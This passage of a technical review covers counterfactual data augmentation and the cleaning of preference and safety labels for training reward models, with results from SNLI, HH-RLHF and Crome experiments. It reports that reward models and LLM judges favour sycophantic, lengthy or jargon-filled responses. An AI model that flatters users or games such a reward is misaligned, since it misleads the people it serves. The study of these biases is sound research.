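| With edits to the verb only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The error is the average squared difference from the perfectly edited model's score, on new data where the misleading feature is unrelated to the label. Editing only the verb removes the misleading feature as intended, but it also removes the number, the more informative of the two relevant features, so the result is worse than with no augmentation.

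More generally, let a be the sum of the squared averages of the edited features. Here a is 0.5², or 0.25. If the squared averages of all the relevant features add up to 1, as they do in this example, and the misleading feature is as strong as above, the error with partial edits is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

Without any edits it is 1/6, so partial edits do harm when a is below 0.5, that is, when they cover less than half of the relevant signal. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their derivation leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features, which exists because both depend on the label. Including that correlation makes partial edits less harmful than they calculated, but their main point still holds.

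They then looked for the same effect in real data. They sorted the SNLI edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words, adding or removing a negation, and changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 originals. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for the model trained without edits, but only 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 69.3%. Training on the broadest type, which replaced whole phrases, did much less harm, probably because it overlapped with several of the others.

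The proportion of edits also matters. When only a tenth of the 7,000 training examples were edits, both models scored 77.3% on negation. The ordinary examples had kept the models from ignoring the other relevant features, but they also reduced the gain on insertions to less than a point.

Adding more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples improved accuracy on MNLI. Adding more edits of the kinds that workers naturally produced helped less. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, the augmented data was better than ordinary SNLI pairs, but with more it was worse. Joshi and He also found that augmentation did not help the stronger model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with augmentation and 59.7% without it, a negligible difference, while RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.0% with augmentation. This is one reason not to assume that a modern language model would benefit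 as much as the Bi-LSTM did.

Their data also supported the suspicion about negative words. Most hypotheses with "no" or "not" were already contradictions in the original pairs, and the edits made the imbalance worse. On MNLI pairs that contained a negative word but weren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% without augmentation to 55.7% with it.

A developer who uses this method on alignment data should therefore write edits for every clause of the labelling rule and vary how the edits express each clause. For example, permission could appear as "She asked me to", "I have his consent" or a forwarded message from the owner. The training set should also include requests that contain such words but still deserve a refusal.

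### Looser edits and training in pairs

One response to these results was to allow edits larger than the minimum. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) took the main concepts from a sentence in a film review, such as "plot devices" or "source material". They then made the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on text of the opposite sentiment, write a new sentence containing those concepts. One reviewer wrote of a video game, "I can't wait to buy it". The model kept the opening of the sentence but ended with a warning that the writer can't recommend the game.

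To compare methods fairly, Howard and colleagues added 2,203 new sentences from each source to the training data of a RoBERTa classifier. Their tighter version, which keeps the longest neutral opening of the original, gave these results:

| Source of added sentences | Human-edited film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 77.9 |
| Antonyms swapped in by a program | 94.2 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 77.6 |
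| *NeuroCounterfactuals* | 94.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 78.7 |
| Crowd workers' edits | 96.1 | 91.9 | 94.5 | 80.3 |

Looser edits did better than mechanical swaps, but their gains over training without augmentation were at most 1.5 points outside film reviews. When Howard and colleagues loosened the edits by dropping the requirement to keep the original concepts, nearly all the results got worse. An edit needs to read naturally while staying close enough to the original to show which difference changed the label.

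This method can mislabel many of the examples it adds. The researchers read 50 of the tighter sentences without knowing the intended sentiment and found that only about half had changed sentiment, though all 50 had the opposite label in the training data. A classifier can evidently improve while learning from many wrong labels, so better accuracy after augmentation does not show that the added labels are right.

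In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the crowd workers' edits but changed the training. They argued that ordinary training encourages a model to rely only on what the editor changed. Suppose one feature is 1 in the original and −1 in the edit, while a second feature is 1 in both. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score, which should be positive for the original and negative for the edit. A weight of 2 on the first feature alone gives scores of 2 and −2, which are both right, while a weight of 2 on the second alone gives 2 for both, which is wrong for the edit. Only the first feature can separate the pair, so training raises its weight rather than the second's.

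To counter this, Qiu and colleagues put each original in the same training batch as its edits and added a contrastive loss. The model turns every example into a vector, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of examples i and j. For example i, a partner p with the same label, and all the examples n in the batch with a different label, the added loss is

−log[exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ))].

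The constant τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small when i is much closer to p than to any n. The n include the edited copy of i, which differs in only a few words, and unrelated examples that differ in many ways, so the model needs more than the edited features to tell i apart from all of them. The full training objective is a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary one.

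The table shows BERT's average accuracy on data from outside the training sources. Every version had the same number of training examples.

| Training method | Sentiment (four data sets) | Sentence pairs (five data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 85.42 | 52.41 |
| With edits, shuffled | 86.34 | 52.69 |
| With edits, in the same batch as their originals | 86.62 | 53.52 |
| With edits, shuffled, contrastive loss added | 87.15 | 54.15 |
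| With edits in the same batch and contrastive loss | 87.66 | 55.59 |

The first two rows match the earlier findings, with a small benefit for sentiment and almost none for sentence pairs. Paired batches and the contrastive loss together added about three points for sentence pairs but did not fully solve the problem with negative words. On the test that adds "and false is not true", BERT still did slightly worse than when trained on the original examples alone, although RoBERTa did better.

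Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of edits per original from one to four. Average accuracy on the outside sentence pairs rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, which they credit to greater diversity. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, which may explain some of the gain. A model trained on 20,000 originals scored 61.2%, which suggests that edits are an efficient use of data. However, most of the advantage over that model came from one of the five tests, which checks whether the model is misled by words that the two sentences share. On the other four, the difference was at most 1.5 points.

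### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models have since made edits cheap, which moves most of the difficulty from writing them to checking their labels. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, began by searching SNLI for two-word phrases that give away the label. Each phrase w gets a score for each label l:

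log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor is larger for common phrases, and the second is larger for phrases that make the label much more likely than usual. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times in contradictions and never with another label, so it scores about 8.2. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of the pairs that contain it are contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. Taking the logarithm of the count keeps common phrases like this one from filling the top of the list.

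For hypotheses containing one of the 20 highest-scoring phrases, GPT-5 mini edited the premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, it added "inside" to a premise about two boys jumping on a trampoline, which made the premise contradict the hypothesis "The boys are outside". An edit passed only if both GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it small, natural and correctly labelled.

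In the validation data built this way, "nobody is" appeared with the contradiction label half the time instead of always. The final training set had 14,631 edits, their originals and an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI pairs. Román Jaimes replaced the random pairs in every round of training. ELECTRA, a small classifier, got both versions right in 81.0% of 468 test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the random pairs in training, it fell to 84.1%, which fits Joshi and He's finding that ordinary examples limit the loss of accuracy.

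This is good evidence that a language model can break links between phrases and labels on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that the classifier improved at the task in general, because the same procedure produced the test pairs. The checks are also not fully independent, because one of the two judges was the model that wrote the edits, and it may approve edits based on its own misunderstandings. Román Jaimes also checked the validation set by hand, but does not report how many edits the judges rejected or how many of the approved ones were wrong.

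A language model's first attempt at a counterfactual edit often fails to change the label, so *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback and has it revise the edit, up to 15 times in one experiment. On average, this nearly doubled the share of edits that changed the label compared with single-attempt methods, but it took much longer. To test the edits as training data, *iFlip* compares a model trained on the originals with one trained on both the originals and the edits. The second model has more training examples, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of counterfactuals from the benefit of extra data. Huang and colleagues separated the two by matching the size of their training sets.

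It may be better to have a language model write many different small edits without aiming for a particular label, and then have people label the results, as Joshi and He proposed in 2021. This adds the variety that crowd workers' edits lacked, and nobody has to assume that an edit produced a given label.

### When the editor has to guess the context

The edits described so far change something relevant and flip the label. Developers can also change an irrelevant detail and keep the label, to teach a model to ignore that detail. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that this can fail when the editor has to guess facts that the text doesn't reveal.

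Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful, whether or not the reviewer liked the product. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward, and one in ten is sarcastic:

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive tone | negative tone |
| Sarcastic | neutral tone | positive tone |

An editor receives a positive review and has to write what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. The reviewer most likely liked the product and wrote sincerely, so the editor writes a negative version. But a sarcastic person who disliked the product could have written the same review, and that person's opposite version would be neutral. The editor never writes the neutral version, so the classifier can't learn from this pair to treat a neutral review like the others.

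If the training data also contained neutral reviews, their edited versions would fill this particular gap, because only a sarcastic reviewer writes neutral reviews in this example. The danger is therefore greatest when the overlooked context is rare. Mouli and colleagues prove with a separate example that a gap can remain even if the editor edits every possible input. In their terms, the classifier should treat x the same as every version that any possible author of x might have written. An editor who assumes the most likely context supplies only some of those versions, so the data can impose a weaker requirement than this but never a stronger one. The result is theoretical, and they did not measure how often the problem arises in practice.

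Their remedy is to give editors all the likely contexts, or to choose among them at random in proportion to their probability. Requests to a chat model often lack context in the same way. For example, "How do I reset the password on this email account?" could be about the user's own account or someone else's. The instructions could require one set of edits for each case, rather than leaving each editor to assume that the account belongs to the user.

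### Wrong labels survive augmentation

Augmentation weakens misleading patterns in the data as a whole, but it does not correct a wrong label on an original example. What happens to that error depends on how the developer labels the edited copy. Suppose a labeller has wrongly marked "How do I reset the password on my email account?" as "refuse":

| Method | Added request | Its label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
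| Edit the request and reverse the recorded label | How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? | comply | two wrong labels, no conflict |
| Edit the request and apply the labelling rule | How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? | refuse | one wrong label, visible as a conflict |
| Ask for a version that deserves the opposite label | How do I change my email password? | comply | one wrong label, visible only if someone compares the requests |

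As in an audit, labeling a new example by reversing the original's recorded label copies any error in that label and hides it. The error would not show up in word counts either, because "password" would appear with each label half the time even if every label were wrong.

Failed edits add errors of their own. Suppose there are two possible labels, a share e of the original labels is wrong, and a share f of the edits fails to change the correct label. If the two problems are independent, reversing the recorded labels makes a share

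e(1 − f) + f(1 − e)

of the new labels wrong. With 10% of the original labels wrong and 5% of the edits failing, 14% of the new labels would be wrong. The added data would be less accurate than the data it was meant to improve. If people applied the rule to each edited example instead and made no mistakes, 1,000 originals and 1,000 edits would contain 100 wrong labels in total. The error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but only because the same 100 errors were now part of a larger set.

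Checking the new labels does not solve this problem. The judges that Román Jaimes used saw the original premise, the new premise and the intended new label, but not the original label, and decided whether the new label was right. If SNLI had wrongly marked an implication as a contradiction, GPT-5 mini would have been told to write an implication, and the judges could correctly have approved almost any small rewording. The wrong label would then have stayed in the training set. It would also have had more influence on training, because the originals of the edited pairs appeared in every round while the other SNLI pairs appeared only in some. Developers should therefore recheck the label of every original they choose to edit, and settle any conflict before they make copies.

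## Repairing preference and safety data

How to repair a conflict depends on its cause. If a labeller overlooked "She asked me to" in the request about a flatmate's password, someone can correct that label. If the labeller didn't know about the exception for permission, every label that person gave to a similar request is doubtful, including the many the audit never sampled. If the rule doesn't specify whether permission counts, any new label will also be a guess until someone rewrites the rule.

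| Cause | Repair | Why a quicker repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edit | Correct the audit and leave the data alone | Changing the label adds an error |
| Slip | Flip the label that the arbitrator found wrong | Deleting the example wastes it |
| Systematic bias | Relabel all of that labeller's work on the clause | Correcting only the audited examples leaves the rest wrong |
| Unclear or contradictory rule | Rewrite the rule, then relabel everything the clause covers | New labels under the old rule will conflict again |
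| Reasonable disagreement | Record a tie or the share of votes | Picking a winner invents a clear preference |
| Useless prompt, or two bad responses | Delete the example | Flipping the label only favours the other bad response |
| Correct labels that happen to favour an irrelevant feature | Add counterfactual pairs | Relabelling changes nothing |

The last cause produces no conflicting labels, because every label can be correct, as in the data where most requests that mentioned a password deserved a refusal.

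Flipping a label works only when there are two options. A harm rating of 3 out of 5 that breaks the expected relation needs a new judgement, because the conflict doesn't show what the rating should have been.

### Flip, delete or relabel

Software that searches for wrong labels also flags correct ones, and this affects some repairs much more than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 preference pairs are mislabeled, and the software flags 250 pairs, 150 of them mislabeled and 100 labeled correctly.

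| Treatment of the 250 flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Flip every label | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Delete every pair | 750 | 50 | 6.7% |
| Have people relabel them, with 4% errors | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Flipping the flagged labels corrects 150 but spoils 100. Flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Deletion reduces the error rate as long as flagged labels are wrong more often than labels in general, a much easier condition to meet. In Song and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF, the arbitrator judged the label wrong in only about a third of the flagged records. If the arbitrator was right, flipping all of them would have added more errors than it removed. They flipped only the labels that the arbitrator had reversed, and gained about half a point of accuracy.

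Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. They cleaned four data sets, used DPO to train Meta's Llama 3 8B on each version, and scored the trained model's responses with a separate reward model. Some methods asked GPT-4o to judge each pair again. Others used reward models, either trained on the data set itself or taken from a public ranking. The rest scored the prompts or measured how much a prompt helped predict the response. Five of the flagging techniques had two versions, one that deleted the flagged pairs and one that flipped their labels.

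Five such methods and four data sets give 20 comparisons. Deletion scored higher on average than flipping in 16 of them. Deletion beat no cleaning in 13, whereas flipping did so in only three. The table gives the average scores for some of the treatments. The scale is arbitrary, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
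| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete pairs where most of six reward models dispute the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of the same pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete only pairs where all six dispute the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

To find out why flipping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions that included no information about the products. The responses were generic or made up, so neither deserved to be chosen. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

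The advantage of majority voting may be overstated, because reward models both selected the pairs to delete and scored the result. GPT-4o also compared responses from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, but ties counted in favour of the cleaned version, so a rate slightly above 50% does not show that cleaning helped. One model won or tied 52.5% of these comparisons even though its average score had fallen by half.

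That model came from the fourth row of the table, which is hard to explain. Deleting the pairs that all six reward models dispute halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, but deleting every pair that most of them dispute, which includes the first set, raised it by a third. Results may vary a lot between training runs, and if so, the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

The method in the last row counts the topics and intentions in each prompt and doesn't use the labels, yet it clearly beat no cleaning on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. An improvement after deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they could not measure how many correct labels each method flagged, because none of the data sets has verified answers.

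Deleting pairs by majority vote worked more reliably on some data sets than on others. It raised the average score for all five base models on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten tests on the other two data sets. Yeh and Li recommend deleting 20% to 30% of pairs, but deleting 10% gave the highest average score in four of their eight cases (two methods on four data sets).

### Flipping a quarter of the labels

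Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got a better result from flipping. They trained a reward model on all the recorded labels and flipped every label that the finished model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a collection of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used DPO to train a small model on each version. An AI judge compared its responses with those of the same model before DPO:

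| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per data set, the gain on HH-RLHF is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, but the gain on TL;DR could. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. However, flipping also made every label agree with the patterns that the reward model had learned from the data as a whole, and the gains may come from that, since more uniform labels are easier to learn from even if some are wrong. The 25% is the share of HH-RLHF labels that one model could not fit, so it does not confirm that a quarter of them are reversed.

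The result also contradicts a similar test by Yeh and Li. They flipped the HH-RLHF labels that agreed least with reward models trained on the same data, and the average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. The two studies used different base models and judges and flipped different shares of the data, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. Until this is known, an arbitrator should confirm that each label is wrong before a developer flips it.

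The main proposal in *RLTHF* is to spend human effort only where AI labels are most doubtful:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, and software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. The software flips the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the other response.
4. People label the pairs just above those.
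5. The reward model trains again on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels it agreed with most. The process then returns to the ranking.

With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. A model trained on the resulting data won 58.1% of its comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on data with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Leaving doubtful AI labels out of training and repeating the human ones were both important. In a separate test with neither step, accuracy reached only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

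However, these experiments used no new human labels. The "human" answers were the recorded labels after a reward model had flipped a quarter of them. Such labels are unusually easy for another reward model to predict. The study is good evidence that targeted relabelling beats random relabelling, but weaker evidence that 6% of the usual human effort is enough.

### When deletion loses correct labels

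Deleting suspect examples does the most damage where the correct label is rare. Suppose 20 requests in a data set of 10,000 say that an account's owner has asked for help. Under the rule, all 20 should be labelled "comply", but labellers have marked 18 of them "refuse". Software that compares similar examples would flag the two correct labels as mistakes. If the developer deletes those two examples, the remaining labels all agree, and a model trained on them will learn to ignore permission. Overall accuracy would barely change, because only two examples in 10,000 are gone. Someone could instead relabel all 20 in a few minutes.

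A developer can guard against this by counting the examples under each clause of the rule before and after cleaning. People should review any clause that has lost most of its examples or has lost all the examples with one of the labels. Deletion is safer for common requests, where other examples cover the same cases.

Deleting examples can make a model worse, even when each deleted example is doubtful. Xu and colleagues varied how many doubtful AI labels they left out of training. Leaving out more helped at first, when many labels were wrong. In later rounds, leaving out fewer worked better, because the labels had become more accurate and the model gained more from seeing a wide range of requests.

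Deletion also discards pairs that have no clear winner. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that medical experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they compared. The researchers kept these pairs as ties with their own term in the training loss, and reported a gain of 1% to 2% in accuracy. The printed formula probably contains a sign error, because it would push the scores of tied responses apart when it should bring them together.

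### Five features that mislead reward models

Counterfactual pairs address a different problem, in which a reward model has learned to favour an irrelevant feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

They began by measuring how much each feature sways a model. They had GPT-4o rewrite every response twice. For example, it might turn a plain answer about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", and then turn that version back into plain language. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because a language model that rewrites a text tends to change other things too, such as its tone. Those changes should affect both rewrites, leaving jargon as the main difference.

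Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, using two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

A model needs to do well on both. If people prefer the jargon in 20% of pairs, a model could also choose it in 20% of pairs, but the wrong ones.

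People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the models did in 60.1%. Across the five features, the models' skew differed from people's by an average of 20.5 points, and miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

The training labels offer a partial explanation. All four models had trained on Skywork, a collection of preference pairs from several sources. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time. Neither figure shows that any label was wrong, because the structured responses may have been better in other ways, or people may just like structure. In the rewritten pairs, people preferred the structured version nearly 90% of the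 time, about as often as the models did.

### What the added pairs did

To reduce the reward models' reliance on a feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response had it. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the existing reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models.

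| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. A single set of 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as separate sets, but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

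Miscalibration rose for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Either rise could be due to chance, but the method makes both likely. Every added pair penalises the feature, and these models already chose structured responses only as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often, so the new pairs moved them further from human preferences. Developers should therefore measure people's preferences first and add pairs only for features that the model chooses more often than people do.

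Those features vary by labeller. The same study tested three language models as judges, including GPT-4o, and they preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Pairs that penalise flattery might therefore help more in data labelled by such judges than in data labelled by people.

The added labels can also be wrong. Making the worse response vaguer should leave the label correct, but turning it into a clear list might make it the better one. If the original label was wrong, the new pair repeats the error.

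The human judgements are another weak point. Agreement is scored as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one split, so three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or a little less if some of them called a tie. The scores for length and sycophancy were 71.9% and 74.1%. On those features, the majority verdict on any one pair was close to random, and no reward model could have matched it well. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. Vagueness also shows the largest improvement in the table, so that result depends on judges who knew what the study was about.

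### Teaching a model what to ignore

This method repairs only the features that someone has thought to list. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid the need for such a list. Their method, Crome, has a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) name five qualities that ought to matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness. If the user asked for a table, format may be one of them. The method then adds three kinds of pair:

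| Pair | How Gemini or the software makes it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Improve one quality of a rejected response | the new version wins |
| Degrade | Worsen one quality of a chosen response | the original wins |
| Neutral | Place two responses under an unrelated question | tie |

The upgrades and degradations train the reward model on which qualities should affect its scores. Editing five qualities instead of one or two also reduces the risk, described by Joshi and He, that a model learns to ignore features the edits leave unchanged.

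The neutral pairs train the reward model to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. A long and a short answer about global warming are equally useless to someone who asked how to cook pasta. If the reward model still scores the long one higher, it must be relying on something other than relevance, and the tie label discourages this without anyone having to identify length as the cause. The assumption that off-topic answers are equally bad is less convincing for safety data. Instructions for making a weapon are worse than a polite refusal whatever the question was, so labeling them a tie would be wrong.

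For a tie, the training loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (As in the medical study, the printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward a gap.)

Srivastava and colleagues filter the new pairs with a reward model trained only on the original data. They keep an upgrade or degradation if that model gives the intended winner a probability below 80%, and a tie if it gives either response more than 70%. This removes pairs that would teach the model nothing new. But it also keeps a larger share of failed edits than of good ones, because the old model's prediction is likely to differ from a wrong label. Suppose 5% of 1,000 edits fail, and the filter keeps 40% of the good ones and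 90% of the failures. That leaves 380 good pairs and 45 bad ones, which raises the share of wrong labels to nearly 11%. They also check the new pairs for qualities such as fluency, but a fluent edit can still fail to make the response better or worse.

Starting from about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, the method produced a training set about 3.5 times as large. The fairest comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data by mixing in responses to other questions. These are the accuracies of a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

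| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | reWordBench | Held-out UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 74.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 74.7 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 74.0 |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome beat RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points on RewardBench. The gains came mostly from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions in three of the six comparisons. It also brought no improvement on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. This is understandable, since those labels contain the same irrelevant patterns the method tries to remove.

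Much of the gain depends on how good the editing model is. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the edits, the advantage over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that the method itself is sound, but the drop suggests that the reward model also learned some of Gemini's judgement.

They also tried other neutral pairs. One kind paired a response with its paraphrase, similar to Wu and colleagues' remedy in *reWordBench*. Another rewrote the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style. All of them did better than upgrades and degradations alone. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and matching the content did so on reWordBench.

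### Pairs of safe and unsafe requests

In safety data, developers can pair two similar requests of which only one deserves a refusal. CoCoNot (2024), a data set about when language models should not comply, has a contrast set of this kind, which pairs requests that a model should answer with ones that it should not. To train a reward model on such a pair, a developer can attach the same two responses to both requests:

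| Request | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How do I reset the password on my email account? | the steps | a refusal |
| How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? | a refusal | the steps |

Suppose the reward model ignores the request and always scores the refusal b points above the steps. Its losses on the two pairs are −log σ(−b) and −log σ(b), which add up to twice the tie loss with b in place of Δ. The total is smallest when b is zero. Training therefore removes any general preference for refusing or complying, and the model can lower the loss further only by using the difference between the requests. If the developer added only the first pair, b would become negative and the model would learn to comply more often, regardless of who owned the account.

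Crome provides some indirect evidence on safety, although its edits changed the responses rather than the requests. Srivastava and colleagues had a Gemma model write several responses to each prompt in WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and used reward models to pick the best. The table compares a reward model trained only on the original pairs with one trained on Crome's data:

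| Responses to choose from | Harmful requests that succeeded, original → Crome | Harmless requests refused, original → Crome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% → 32.2% | 7.4% → 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% → 36.4% | 6.3% → 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% → 39.4% | 5.8% → 6.0% |

When choosing among 32 responses, Crome picked 2.7 points fewer harmful answers than the other reward model and 0.2 points more needless refusals, which is a good trade-off. Both models picked more harmful answers as the number of responses grew, but the increase was slower with Crome.

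The experiment only selected among responses a model had already written, so it does not show how a model trained on the repaired data would behave. A developer who adds paired requests should measure both rates before and after training, using requests written by someone who did not write the training pairs.
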